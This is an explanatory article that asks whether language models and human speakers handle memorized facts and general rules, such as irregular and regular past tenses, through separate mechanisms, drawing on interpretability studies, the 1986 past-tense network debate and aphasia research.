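# Do language models store facts and apply rules through separate routes?

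## What a separate route would mean

Most English verbs form the past tense by adding "-ed", as in "walked" and "played". Linguists call these forms regular because a general pattern predicts them. Around 180 verbs have irregular past tenses, such as "went", which speakers have to learn one by one. Speakers can also inflect verbs they have never heard. McClelland and Patterson describe the usual test in *Rules or Connections in Past-Tense Inflections*. An experimenter shows a picture of a man who is "ricking" and asks what he did yesterday. Most people answer "ricked", which they can't have memorized because "rick" is a nonce word that psychologists invented for the test.

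Psychologists have disagreed since the 1980s about how speakers produce regular and irregular word forms. According to the dual-route theory, speakers retrieve irregular forms from memory and can use a different mechanism to build regular forms by rule. According to the single-system account, one network of graded associations produces both.

Language models, neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text, show a similar contrast. A model can complete "The capital of France is", even though the answer can't be worked out from the word "France". It can also add two numbers without having seen the equation before, as *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) points out. In *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026) discuss these two cases alongside "jumped" and "went", and observe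 that transformers, the networks behind current language models, do both jobs within a single architecture. That architecture could still contain a separate route for either job, meaning a part that researchers can damage or alter to make the model worse at one job without affecting the other. Whether it does is an open question.

### Facts, rules and exceptions

A memorized item is one whose answer does not follow from other items, so a learner has to store something specific to it. A rule is a pattern that a learner can apply to items it has not seen. Farné and colleagues measure both kinds of learning in a toy model simple enough to solve mathematically. Each training example is a random list of numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, the label is the sign of a fixed weighted sum of the numbers, and for the rest it is set by a coin flip. They test memory by counting the learner's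 errors on the coin-flip examples from training, and they test the rule by counting its errors on new inputs. The learner is not told which examples follow the rule, just as English text does not mark "went" as irregular.

An exception is a memorized item for which a rule would give a different answer. "Went" is an exception because the regular pattern gives "goed", which young children sometimes say. Paris, as the capital of France, is not an exception because no rule gives a different capital. A rule has to give an answer for an item before we can ask whether a model computes that answer as well as recalling the memorized one. Correct arithmetic has no exceptions, so researchers who want them have to add them. In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) did this by training small transformers on four-digit sums, 5% of which had wrong answers.

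"Rule" also has a stricter sense. The rules that McClelland and Patterson argue against are discrete and symbolic, and apply to every verb stem regardless of its sound, meaning or frequency. Kirov and Cotterell (2018), in *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, use a much broader sense, in which any system that picks up systematic, predictable patterns would count as rule-governed. The broader sense is safer for language models. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) attributes their arithmetic to a "bag of heuristics", and a model that gets an unseen sum right this way has generalized without doing anything like long addition.

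Much of the dispute about humans is about frequency, which linguists count in two ways. Type frequency is the number of different words that follow a pattern. The regular past tense has a very high type frequency, and McClelland and Patterson say it covers 86% of the 1,000 most common verbs. Token frequency is how often one particular word occurs. "Went" has a high token frequency, but its pattern has almost no type frequency because it covers only "go" and a few compounds such as "undergo".

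Models memorize both capital cities and poems, but in different ways. *FictionalQA* (2025) uses the term "verbatim memorization" only when a model, given the start of a training passage, reproduces the rest exactly. In factual memorization, the model answers questions about a fact that appeared only in training documents, and the questions can be worded completely differently from those documents. Like a rule, a fact is therefore somewhat independent of particular wording, although it covers only one case.

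That independence is only partial. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (Nishida, Shikoda and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on the same factual questions under different names for the same person or thing, such as "Pelé" and "Edson Arantes do Nascimento". The models were fairly robust to changes in spelling and punctuation, but less so to aliases and abbreviations. In a preliminary check on one model, Pythia-12B, results were inconsistent for 23.7% of the pairs.

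Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, taught two small models the capitals of invented countries, always in the form "The capital of X is Y." One model had earlier seen other facts in five forms, including questions and dialogue, while the other had seen those facts only as statements. Both learned to complete the trained sentence almost perfectly. When the request was instead a list entry, "- Capital of X:", which neither had seen in training, the model with the varied history answered 97.7% correctly and the other 0.0%. When the earlier practice was on currencies instead of capitals, accuracy was still 90.0%. So recalling a capital seems to depend on both something specific to the country and a general retrieval skill. Any theory that separates facts from rules has to account for this skill, because it carries over to new facts much as a rule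 does.

### The parts of a transformer

A transformer first cuts text into tokens, which are whole words if the words are common and fragments if they are not. (The "token" in "token frequency" has an older, unrelated meaning.) *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) describes the 50,304-token vocabulary of Pythia-70m, a small open model. "Go" is token 564 and "goes" is token 4566, and nothing in the numbers connects them. "Uphold" is one token, but "upholds" is split into "up" and "holds".

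The past-tense debate is awkward to apply to language models because forms that are regular for people may not be regular for a model. An English reader can see the ending on "goes", but the model receives "go" and "goes" as two unrelated symbols. Solinsky and Pakhomov compare the model's task with hundreds of common verbs to the one speakers face with irregular forms.

Each token picks out a vector, a list of numbers, from a table. In Pythia-70m the list has 512 entries. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, six in this model, and each layer adds to it:

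new vector = old vector + attention output + MLP output

The running total is called the residual stream, and each token position has its own. Since layers only add to the stream, an early result stays there unless a later addition cancels it. After the last layer, the model compares the final vector with every token in the vocabulary. The closer the match, the higher the probability that the token comes next.

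Attention heads are the only components that move information from one position to another. A head computes a query vector for the current token, and a key vector and a value vector for that token and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more of the corresponding value the head copies to the current position. The feed-forward layers, usually called MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers, work on each position separately. They expand the vector, apply a nonlinear function and shrink it again. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes them as the place where researchers often locate the more abstract processing. The weights, which are the numbers that define all these operations, hold whatever the model has learned about "went" and "-ed". They stay fixed once training ends, whereas activations, the vectors that flow through the model, change with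 every input.

The phrase "The dogs in the park" takes the verb "are", not "is". Solinsky and Pakhomov traced how Pythia-70m gets this right. The vector for "dogs" carries a plural mark from the start. Attention copies the mark to the last word, "park", where it suppresses a feature that would otherwise favour singular verbs. Such a chain is a circuit, the subset of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. This circuit uses the token table, attention and MLP layers together, which is evidence against the idea that grammar belongs to one type of component and facts to another.

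### Probes and ablations

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from a model's activations. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used probes on 25 models. They fed in sentences containing words such as "walk", "walked", "jump" and "jumped", recorded the residual stream at each layer, and trained one probe to identify the grammatical form and another the underlying word. In English, the probe for grammatical form was right about 90 to 100% of the time throughout the layers.

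A classifier can reach such a score by memorizing its training words. To allow for this, Li and Subramani trained identical classifiers on random labels and subtracted their accuracy from the original score. The difference was 0.4 to 0.6 for grammatical form but close to zero for word identity, even in early layers where raw accuracy on word identity was 80% or more.

Finding information in a model does not show that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses that probing is correlational. Solinsky and Pakhomov found, for example, that only some of the features that mark plural nouns in Pythia-70m affect the verb.

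Ablation means disabling or replacing part of a model to see which behaviour depends on it. Solinsky and Pakhomov used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector as a short list of features, some of which a person can interpret. In sentences like "The dogs that the woman sees", they took a plural feature on "dogs" and set it to the value it has on "dog". For the strongest such feature, this moved the model's choice of verb 64% of the way towards the singular. Giving "dog" the value from "dogs" moved it only 21% of the way towards the plural. So the model does use this feature, and the singular seems to be its default.

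Interventions can mislead too. In the same study, forcing one feature on strongly promoted plural verbs, but the model did not use that feature in the long-distance agreement the researchers were studying. Ablation can also make a fact look lost when the model has only lost access to it. Jang and colleagues took the model that scored 0.0% on the list request and replaced the single vector immediately before the answer with its counterpart from the trained sentence. Accuracy rose to 96.3%. Someone who had seen only the failure could easily have concluded that the model had never stored the capitals.

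### Three senses of "separable"

Two abilities can be separable in a model's behaviour, in its components, or in the computation it performs on a single item. Evidence for one kind of separability is often not evidence for the others.

Separability in behaviour is the easiest kind to establish and the least informative. A network might extend "-ed" to nonce verbs but never extend the pattern of "went" to anything. Kirov and Cotterell, whose networks handle both regular and irregular verbs, say they cannot tell whether two separable paths exist inside. *Understanding or Memorizing?* (2026), a study of German articles, similarly notes that high scores on grammar tests may come from abstract rules or from memorized patterns. In the toy model of Farné and colleagues, stronger regularization, a penalty on large weights during training, can improve performance on the rule while degrading recall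 of the facts. This happens even though the learner is a single function with a single training objective and no built-in store for facts. The behavioural difference doesn't show whether different weights have come to handle the rule and the facts.

The definition of a separate route applies to that further question, which concerns components. A component might be an attention head, an MLP layer or a direction, which is a particular combination of many numbers in a vector. Solinsky and Pakhomov show why directions matter with a three-number example. Suppose a network represents "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). With suitable changes to its weights, and provided no nonlinear function interferes, the network could use (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) instead and behave exactly as before. Switching off the first number would now disturb all three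 concepts, even though they are still just as distinct. Ablating single neurons can therefore miss a real separation. Weights have directions too. A weight matrix is a sum of simple pieces, each of which responds to one direction and writes to another, and researchers can delete some pieces and keep the rest. If deleting certain pieces harms recall but leaves rule application intact, the model has a separate route for recall, even if no single neuron belongs to it.

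Even if a model has cleanly separate sets of components for adding "-ed" and for recalling stored forms, it might run both on every verb, including "go", or use each set only for the verbs that need it. Average scores after an ablation could look the same in either case. To find out which happens, researchers have to look inside the model as it processes individual verbs. For example, they could probe for the regular form "goed" when the model is about to produce "went".

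### Switching, override and one graded system

Three hypotheses describe what a model might do with such an item. Du and colleagues proposed two of them for wrong sums that a model has memorized, and both also apply to verbs. Both involve a rule and a store of answers, so someone who thinks models use two mechanisms could accept either.

Under switching, the system looks up memorized items without applying the rule. Given "go", it retrieves "went" and never computes "goed".

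Under the override hypothesis, the system always applies the rule, and a stored answer replaces the result late in processing. Given "go", the earlier layers compute something equivalent to "goed", and a later layer then adds enough support for "went" to make it the output. Du and colleagues call this "selective outputting". Their abstract also states that memorization "builds on, rather than overrides" reasoning. This is consistent with the hypothesis, because they are denying that memorization shuts down reasoning, while the hypothesis concerns only which answer the system outputs.

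The remaining hypothesis applies the single-system account to language models. On this account, when the model is given "go", one network of associations supports "went" strongly and "-ed" weakly, without a lookup ever taking over from a rule. How strongly the network supports each form depends on how often that form occurs and which other verbs resemble "go".

A trace of "goed" inside a model that produces "went" would be evidence against switching. It would not distinguish override from a graded system, because the regular ending can also be partly active in a graded system. To distinguish those two, researchers would have to find a part of the model whose removal changes "went" to "goed" but leaves "walked" unchanged.

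## The 1986 past-tense network and the dispute over frequency

The modern dispute over the past tense began in 1986 with a small neural network that produced both "walked" and "went" from one set of connections. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs*, the psychologists Rumelhart and McClelland wanted to show that behaviour can follow a rule even if the mechanism that produces it doesn't contain the rule. They compared language to a honeycomb, whose regular shape comes from balls of wax pressing against each other.

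Their test case was a well-known sequence in children's speech. At first, children use only a few past tenses, mostly common irregular ones such as "came" and "went", and usually get them right. Later they use many more verbs, add "-ed" to made-up verbs, and sometimes say "goed" or "wented" where they used to say "went". These errors become rare over several years. Many psychologists thought that children who say "goed" must have learned a rule, since they would not have heard the word from adults.

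### How the network worked

The network was trained to take the sound of a verb's stem and produce the sound of its past tense. It had a fixed set of input units, each either on or off, so Rumelhart and McClelland had to represent each word as a set of properties. They split words into overlapping triples of sounds. "Came" has three: the start of the word with "k" and "a", then "k-a-m", then "a" and "m" with the end of the word. Giving every possible triple of English sounds its own unit would have taken more than 42,000 units, so they described each triple by 16 combinations of broader phonetic features, such as "interrupted consonant, vowel, interrupted consonant". This reduced the number of units to 460. They also deliberately blurred the code by switching on many units that nearly matched. Words that sound alike therefore share many active units, and what the network learns about one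 affects the others.

Each of the 460 input units had a connection to each of 460 output units, which makes 211,600 weights, with no layer in between. To decide whether an output unit came on, the program added up the weights from all active inputs and compared the total with that unit's threshold:

probability of coming on = 1 / (1 + exp(−(total − threshold) / T))

This is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant T sets how random the units are.

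During training, the program compared each output unit with the correct past tense. If a unit was off when it should have been on, the program raised the weight from every active input by 1 and lowered its threshold by 1. If a unit was wrongly on, it did the reverse. It left correct units alone. The procedure was the same for "walk" and "go", and the network received no labels marking which verbs were irregular.

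A miniature version of the network, with eight inputs and eight outputs, shows how errors like "goed" can arise. Each input pattern switches on one unit from 1, 2 and 3, one from 4, 5 and 6, and one from 7 and 8. The rule keeps the first two units and swaps 7 and 8, so 2-5-8 becomes 2-5-7. The pattern 1-4-7 is an exception and stays the same. Rumelhart and McClelland first trained this network on the exception and one regular pattern, 20 times each. It then got each output unit right close to 90% of the time. With only two patterns to learn, it made no difference that one followed the rule.

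They then trained it on all 18 possible patterns, 17 of which follow the rule. After ten rounds, the network treated the exception as regular. After 40 rounds it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and it was nearly always right only after about 500. By then it had strong connections from units 1 and 4 to output 7, and other weights had changed to keep similar patterns, such as 1-5-7, from going wrong. So the network stored the exception as changes to the same weights that handled the rule.

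### Training, "goed" and new verbs

The full network went through a similar sequence. Rumelhart and McClelland trained it for ten rounds on ten very common verbs, eight of them irregular. They then added 410 verbs of medium frequency, 334 regular and 76 irregular, and ran another 190 rounds on all 420. They kept 86 rarer verbs for a final test.

To look for errors, Rumelhart and McClelland gave the program a few candidate answers for each verb and measured how much of the network's output each one could account for. For "give", the candidates were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". In the first ten rounds, the correct forms of the common irregular verbs became much stronger than the alternatives. When the 410 new verbs were added, the regularized forms became stronger than the correct ones and stayed so until about round 30, after which the correct forms remained stronger. Forms like "gived"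 were stronger than forms like "gaved" early on, but the latter caught up, which roughly matches the order in children. These "errors" are relative strengths of answers that the researchers supplied, not selections from all possible words. They estimated that considering all possible words would have taken more than three years of computer time.

Token frequency had almost no part in this result. By the end of training, the network had received each of the ten common verbs 200 times and each of the other 410 verbs 190 times, a far smaller difference than in real speech. Type frequency displaced "went", because hundreds of different verbs now took "-ed". Rumelhart and McClelland acknowledge that they presented all the medium-frequency verbs equally often, and suggest that finer differences in frequency might have brought some results closer to the data on children.

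The network set more than 90% of the output units correctly on the 86 new verbs, and almost 85% on the 14 irregular ones among them. For this test, the researchers let it choose from a wide range of sound strings and counted every answer whose strength reached 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. It gave both "clinged" and "clung" for "cling", and both "weeped" and "wept" for "weep". For 60 of the 72 regular verbs, the correct past tense was among its answers. It never chose the wrong version of the regular ending, which sounds different in "walked", "jogged" and "sweated".

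Rumelhart and McClelland concluded that a child need not work out what the rules are, "nor even that there are rules". They described the network as having no separate route for irregular verbs, since its weights do not represent those verbs "in any separable way".

### The objections of Pinker and Prince

Two years later, Pinker and Prince's *On Language and Connectionism* criticized the network in detail. Some of the objections concern how it coded sounds. In Oykangand, an Australian language, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". Both words break down into the same triples, so the code represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" sound similar but share no triples. The network could also learn to reverse words, turning "pit" into "tip", as easily as it could learn to copy them, although no known language forms words by reversal. These are good reasons to reject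 the 1986 coding, but they do not count against every network, and later neural models of inflection represent sounds in other ways.

A deeper objection is that the network represents only how verbs sound, not which words they are. "Ring" and "wring" sound the same, but their past tenses are "rang" and "wrung", so a system whose only input is sound can't get both right. Some verbs also take a regular past tense despite sounding like irregular ones, as when an army "ringed" a city or a baseball player "flied out". Pinker and Prince explain that irregular past tenses belong to verb roots. The verb in "ringed the city" comes from the noun "ring", so it takes the regular ending.

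Pinker and Prince also judged the test on new verbs much more harshly than the network's designers had. They counted failures on 24 of the 72 regular verbs, or 33%. Rumelhart and McClelland had reported 60 successes. The counts differ because the network gave both the correct past tense and a wrong one for 12 verbs, which Pinker and Prince counted as failures. Some of the mistakes were very unlike human ones. The network produced "membled" for "mailed" and "toureder" for "toured", and no answer reached the threshold for "jump" or "pump". Pinker and Prince trace these errors to the lack of a variable, a symbol that stands for any stem whatever its sound. A rule that adds "-ed" to a stem works on "jump" even if the speaker has never met a similar verb, whereas the network must rely on features that "jump" shares with verbs from training.

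Rumelhart and McClelland had pointed out that young children also make mistakes with unfamiliar verbs. In a classic experiment, kindergarten and first-grade children gave made-up verbs a regular past tense only 51% of the time. But children improve as they grow up, and Pinker and Prince reply that no adult has trouble forming the past tense of "glare".

Pinker and Prince's objection to the training schedule is their strongest against the claim about children. The network began to regularize exactly when the share of regular verbs jumped from 20% to about 80%. They checked records of children's speech and found that about half of the verbs children used were regular at every stage, with no rise before the errors began. One child, Eve, heard adults use irregular verbs three times as often as regular ones. Plurals follow a similar course even though few nouns are irregular. A boy called Adam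 said "feet" nine times in the recordings before he first said "foots". Pinker and Prince suspect that something else delays the errors. A child may have to work out that "went" is the past tense of "go" before starting to learn how the two forms are related.

Pinker and Prince did not deny that frequency matters. They sketched a simple program that proposes rules, strengthens a rule each time a new verb fits it, and lets the rules compete. This program can also begin with "spoke" and later prefer "speaked". So we cannot tell whether a learner has rules from an early period of correct forms followed by "goed". We also cannot tell from finding nothing that looks like a rule inside the network, because, as they note, nobody could point to a rule in the circuit diagram of a computer that proves theorems.

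### Words and rules

Pinker and his colleagues developed these ideas into the best-known version of the dual-route theory, which they call words and rules. On this theory, an irregular past tense such as "held" is a word with its own entry in memory, much like "hold". Pinker and Prince support this with the rare verb "forgo". People readily say that they will "forgo the pleasure" of something, but they balk at "forwent", apparently because they need to be familiar with the past tense itself. Regular verbs don't show this gap. For example, "eked out" sounds no stranger than "eke out".

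The rule is symbolic, so it can add "-ed" to any verb. It is also a default that applies whenever memory supplies no past tense. Speakers don't say "holded" because of blocking, in which a specific stored form prevents the general rule from applying. When a speaker needs the past tense of "hold", the memory search and the rule start together. The search finds "held" and stops the rule before it produces "holded". A new verb such as "rick" has no stored past tense, so the rule finishes and produces "ricked".

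The same mechanism explains "goed". A child whose memory of "went" is still weak may fail to retrieve it in time, so nothing blocks the rule. Each time the child hears "went", the memory grows stronger and the errors become rarer.

Blocking is close to switching, since the system never finishes "holded", but it can leave a partial trace of the regular form because the rule has already started when memory stops it. Under override, the system would complete "holded" and then replace it.

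The theory includes two concessions to its opponents. The first is that memory for irregular verbs is associative, like the 1986 network, which is why people sometimes offer "splung" as the past tense of the made-up verb "spling". The two sides still dispute whether regular verbs need more than associative memory. The second concession is that people can store regular forms, although they don't have to. Someone who says both "dived" and "dove" must have stored "dived", because otherwise "dove" would block it. Frequency strongly affects how natural people judge such regular forms to sound, but it has no such effect on their judgments of other regular past tenses.

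### The reply in 2002

McClelland and Patterson answered the theory in 2002 by testing its predictions one at a time, starting with the idea that children discover the rule suddenly. Pinker and his colleagues had noted that Adam's first error like "goed" fell within a three-month period in which he went from never marking regular past tenses to always marking them. James Hoeffner reexamined the data and found that one could equally well describe a six-month period in which the rate rose from 24% to 44%. The 100% figure rested on eight observations. In all three children he studied, marking became reliable over about a year, and the date of the first error did not help predict marking. This is good evidence against a sudden discovery but weaker evidence against rules in general, since Pinker and Prince's own sketch has rules that gain strength gradually.

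The next question was whether people apply the regular ending equally readily to all verbs, however they sound. Prasada and Pinker (1993) asked people to rate and produce past tenses for invented verbs, some similar to real verbs ("plip") and others strange ("ploamph"). Similarity to real irregular verbs made irregular past tenses more acceptable. Ratings of regular past tenses also fell for strange verbs, but Prasada and Pinker attributed this to the oddness of the verbs themselves. The effect disappeared when they subtracted people's ratings of the stems. McClelland and Patterson object that the subtraction may have removed a real effect.

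Albright and Hayes (2003) avoided the problem by using only nonce verbs that sound like good English. They varied how reliable the pattern was among similar real verbs. For example, more than 300 verbs in their collection end in a sound like the last one in "rush" or "laugh", and all are regular. People rated regular past tenses higher when the nonce verb belonged to such a group. The effect remained after Albright and Hayes allowed for competition from irregular patterns. A rule that ignores the sound of the stem does not predict this effect. The result is still consistent with rules that apply to narrower groups of verbs and carry different degrees of confidence.

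McClelland and Patterson argued that meaning matters too. In an experiment by Michael Ramscar, people preferred "frank" as the past tense of the made-up verb "frink" when they saw it without context or in a context that suggested a meaning like "drink". They moved towards "frinked" when the context suggested "blink". Their choices did not depend on whether they thought the verb came from a noun, contrary to Pinker and Prince's explanation of "ringed". Defenders of words and rules reply that verbs usually keep their irregular forms when their meanings change. For example, people "took a bath" whether they washed or lost money. Both observations can be true, because Ramscar's verbs were new and had no settled past tense, while "took" is extremely familiar.

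German offers a different test because its plural "-s" applies to only a small minority of nouns. Pinker's side had argued that "-s" is still the default, used whenever memory fails, which would mean that a regular pattern does not need high type frequency. A default should not depend on the kind of name, but McClelland and Patterson cite data collected by Hahn and Nakisa in which speakers used "-s" almost uniformly only for surnames. Two members of the Mann family are "Manns", but two girls called Ulrike can be "Ulriken". McClelland and Patterson also reject the claim that brain damage can impair regular verbs alone, and attribute the apparent cases to difficulties with speech sounds.

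McClelland and Patterson also argue for a single system on the grounds that most irregular verbs are partly regular. Of the 181 irregular verbs on Pinker and Prince's list, 59% have a past tense ending in "d" or "t", as regular verbs do. "Kept", for example, preserves the consonants of "keep" and adds the regular "t" sound, so only the vowel is unexpected. Most of the others, such as "sang", preserve the consonants of the stem. By McClelland and Patterson's count, 177 of the 181 follow the regular pattern at least in part, and only "be", "go" and two compounds of "go" do not. A single network can produce most of "kept" with the weights that produce "helped" and change only the vowel. If memory supplies "kept" as a whole and the rule plays no part, its resemblance to regular verbs does not help produce it. This is an advantage for the single-system account, although a defender of words and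 rules could say that the resemblance is left over from the history of English and that speakers today memorize the result.

McClelland and Patterson grant that a rule-based theory could match all this evidence if its rules had degrees of strength, developed gradually, responded to sound and meaning, and worked alongside information about particular words. Experiments might be unable to distinguish such a theory from a network. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012) say that it is unclear who won the debate, but that research on language has absorbed the 1986 model's main ideas.

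### Why frequency effects do not prove two routes

Supporters of two routes have also relied on reaction times. In a typical experiment, people see a verb and say its past tense as fast as they can. They are slower when an irregular past tense is rare, while frequency makes less difference for regular verbs. Statisticians call this an interaction, because the effect of frequency depends on whether the verb is regular. This seems to be what one would expect if people retrieve irregular forms from memory and build regular forms by rule, since practice would help only with retrieval.

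A single system can produce the same interaction. Suppose the strength of the correct past tense is the logistic function of F + C, where F is the frequency of that form and C is the support it gets from similar verbs. An irregular verb with no support from similar verbs has C = 0. If F rises from 1 to 3, its strength rises from 0.73 to 0.95. A regular verb gets support from many similar verbs, so let C = 3. The same rise in F then raises its strength only from 0.982 to 0.998. The system applies the same formula to both verbs, but the gain is about 14 times smaller for the regular verb because it is already near the flat top of the curve. If stronger answers are also faster, an experimenter will find a large frequency effect for irregular verbs and hardly any for regular ones.

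A race between two routes gives a similar pattern. Suppose the rule always takes 550 milliseconds, while lookup takes 700 for a rare form and 500 for a common one. Only lookup can produce an irregular past tense, so a speaker produces a common irregular form 200 milliseconds faster than a rare one. Either route can produce a regular past tense, and the speaker uses whichever finishes first. The rule produces the rare form in 550 milliseconds and lookup produces the common one in 500, so the difference is only 50 milliseconds.

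| | Rare form | Common form | Benefit of frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, irregular verb | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.22 |
| One system, regular verb | 0.982 | 0.998 | 0.016 |
| Race, irregular verb | 700 ms | 500 ms | 200 ms |
| Race, regular verb | 550 ms | 500 ms | 50 ms |

In a race between the two routes, the rule would finish 150 milliseconds before lookup for a rare irregular verb and produce an error like "goed". To prevent this, either blocking must begin before memory has fully retrieved the word, or speakers must hold back the rule's answer until lookup finishes.

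The two accounts do differ on rare regular forms. In the single system, frequency matters more as a form gets rarer. If F goes from −2 to 0 for the regular verb, its strength rises from 0.73 to 0.95, an effect as large as the one for the irregular verb. In the race account, lookup might take 900 milliseconds for one rare form and 700 for another, but the rule would produce both in 550, so frequency would have no effect. It would matter only for forms common enough that lookup finishes before the rule.

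Alegre and Gordon (1999) found frequency effects for common regular forms but not for rare ones, which fits the race model better than this simple single-system model. The finding is not enough to settle the matter, though, because people in such experiments decide whether a string of letters is a word. That task may draw on stored forms even if speakers normally build the same forms by rule.

Another way to look for two routes is to try to make people favour one of them. In *Past tense route priming*, Cohen-Shikora and Balota (2013) had younger and older adults produce past tenses in blocks of mainly regular verbs, such as "reach", or mainly irregular ones, such as "teach". Each block also contained target verbs, half regular and half irregular. Both age groups were faster on regular targets than on irregular ones in the mainly regular blocks, and the reverse was true in the mainly irregular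 blocks.

The context effect may arise because a run of "-ed" sounds makes the next "-ed" easier to say. To test this, Cohen-Shikora and Balota put the same targets among nonwords, some of which ended in "-ed", and the effect disappeared. They conclude that the surrounding verbs had biased people towards one of two distinct processes. The context effect is better evidence for two routes than the frequency interaction, because a fixed curve like the one in the worked example can't reverse which kind of verb is faster. A single network could produce this reversal if recent practice temporarily raised or lowered its tendency to add the regular ending. The nonword experiment limits that explanation, since the change would have to come from inflecting real verbs and not just from encountering the ending.

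## Patients who lose regular or irregular verbs

Reaction-time experiments study healthy speakers, in whom two routes would normally work together. Brain damage might disable one route and spare the other, so researchers studied people with aphasia, a language impairment that often follows a stroke. People with nonfluent aphasia speak with effort in short phrases and tend to leave out endings such as "-ed". They usually have damage to the left frontal lobe, often in Broca's area. People with fluent aphasia speak easily but have trouble finding words. Their damage is usually further back, in the left temporal lobe or where it borders the parietal lobe. If the frontal region applies rules and the temporal region stores words, nonfluent patients should have more trouble with regular forms such as "walked", and fluent patients with irregular forms such as "went".

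### Opposite deficits

Ullman, Corkin and colleagues (1997), in *A neural dissociation within language*, reported two patients who fit this prediction. The patients completed pairs of sentences such as "Today I dig a hole. Yesterday I ___ a hole." FCL, a nonfluent patient with damage towards the front of the left hemisphere, gave the correct past tense for 69% of irregular verbs but only 20% of regular verbs and 5% of made-up ones. JLU, a fluent patient with damage where the left temporal and parietal lobes meet, scored 63% on irregular verbs and 90% on regular ones. JLU also added "-ed" to many irregular verbs, as in "digged". Healthy people of similar age and education got at least 96% right on both regular and irregular verbs.

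The team found a similar contrast between degenerative diseases. Alzheimer's disease damages the temporal lobes more than the frontal lobes. Patients who had severe trouble naming objects made more errors on irregular verbs than on regular ones, and only their errors on irregular verbs rose with their naming errors. Parkinson's disease damages the basal ganglia, deep structures that work with the frontal lobes to control movement. Patients with severely reduced movement did worse on regular and made-up verbs. Huntington's disease damages other parts of the basal ganglia and causes movements that patients can't suppress. These patients overused the regular ending, saying "walkeded" and "dugged". "Dugged" is awkward for the idea of blocking, because retrieving "dug" should have stopped the rule. Ullman's explanation is that the disease also leaves patients unable to suppress the ending.

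Also in 1997, William Marslen-Wilson and Lorraine Tyler reported opposite deficits in a different kind of task. People usually recognize a word faster if they have just encountered a related one, an effect called priming. In nonfluent patients, "found" still primed "find", but "walked" did not prime "walk". A patient with temporal-lobe damage showed the reverse. The patients had to recognize words, not produce them, so trouble pronouncing "walked" can't explain the result, though trouble hearing its ending might. A larger study by the same group, *Dissociations in processing past tense morphology* (2002), compared patients with damage in the same two areas. Five nonfluent patients had damage that included the left inferior frontal gyrus, which contains Broca's area, and four who had survived a brain infection had extensive damage to the lower temporal lobe.

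### From opposite deficits to two mechanisms

JLU's scores alone would be weak evidence for two mechanisms, because the ability that suffers more from damage may have been harder to begin with. The formula from the discussion of frequency, in which a form's strength depends on its frequency (F) plus its support from similar verbs (C), shows how uniform damage to a single system could seem to affect mainly irregular verbs. With F = 3, the irregular verb (C = 0) had a strength of 0.95 and the regular one (C = 3) had 0.998. If damage subtracts 2 from both sums, the irregular verb falls to 0.73 but the regular one only to 0.98.

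Neural networks can behave in the same way. Penke and Westermann (2006), in *Broca's area and inflectional morphology*, built a network that inflects all verbs by a single mechanism. When they damaged the whole network, it developed a selective deficit in irregular verbs.

FCL's scores are harder to explain this way. In the worked example, subtracting the same amount from both sums never puts the regular verb below the irregular one. Even if damage removed all the support from similar verbs, reducing C to 0, the two sums would only become equal. Together, FCL and JLU form a double dissociation, a pair of lesions in which one impairs task A more than task B and the other does the reverse. This rules out the explanation that one task is harder. Many neuropsychologists go further and infer that each task has its own mechanism.

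But the scores show only that each kind of verb depends more on some part of the brain than the other kind does. Damage to only one route should harm one kind of verb and spare the other. Yet FCL got almost a third of even the irregular verbs wrong, and JLU got a tenth of even the regular verbs wrong. Both patients scored well below healthy people on these verbs. Strokes are large and may have damaged both routes, so the scores don't refute the dual-route theory, but they don't isolate a route either.

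In 1995, David Plaut showed that a network could produce a double dissociation without having a module for each task. His network read words through their meanings. Direct connections produced a roughly correct meaning from a word's spelling, and "clean-up" units then moved it towards the exact one. Every word used both parts. Yet damage to the direct connections impaired abstract words more than concrete ones, while severe damage to the clean-up units impaired concrete words more. This happened because concrete words had more features of meaning in this network, so the clean-up units could do more to repair them. Someone who saw only the lesion results might have concluded that the network had separate modules for concrete and abstract words. Plaut also found that lesions of the same size in the same place had varying effects, which is a reason for caution about single patients such as FCL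 and JLU.

Supporters of two routes can accept this and still ask for a network that loses regular verbs. In *Neural correlates of lexicon and grammar*, Ullman, Pancheva and colleagues (2005) acknowledge that networks can produce double dissociations but say that none had produced the one between regular and irregular verbs. The request is reasonable because results from one network often don't carry over to another. *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020) tested two networks and found that the method of damage changed the pattern of errors in only one. Changes to the training patterns also mattered more than expected.

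### A network with sound and meaning

Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg built the best-known candidate in 1999. As McClelland and Patterson describe it, the network has units for the sounds it receives, units for the sounds it produces, and units for meaning in between, with one meaning unit for each word and another that signals the past tense. All these units can contribute to any familiar past tense, but not equally. The sound of "go" doesn't predict "went", so the network relies on the meaning unit for that word. A made-up verb has no meaning, so the network has to rely on its sound.

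When Joanisse and Seidenberg damaged the meaning units, the network did worse on irregular verbs than on regular and made-up ones, much like JLU. When they damaged the sound units, it did worst on made-up verbs. This is a double dissociation between irregular and made-up verbs, but Ullman and colleagues stress that after damage to the sound units, performance on regular and irregular verbs did not reliably differ overall. The network did better on regular verbs when the two kinds were equally frequent, and only some of the most severely damaged versions did reliably worse on them. The network therefore doesn't reproduce FCL's scores of 20% on regular verbs and 69% on irregular ones.

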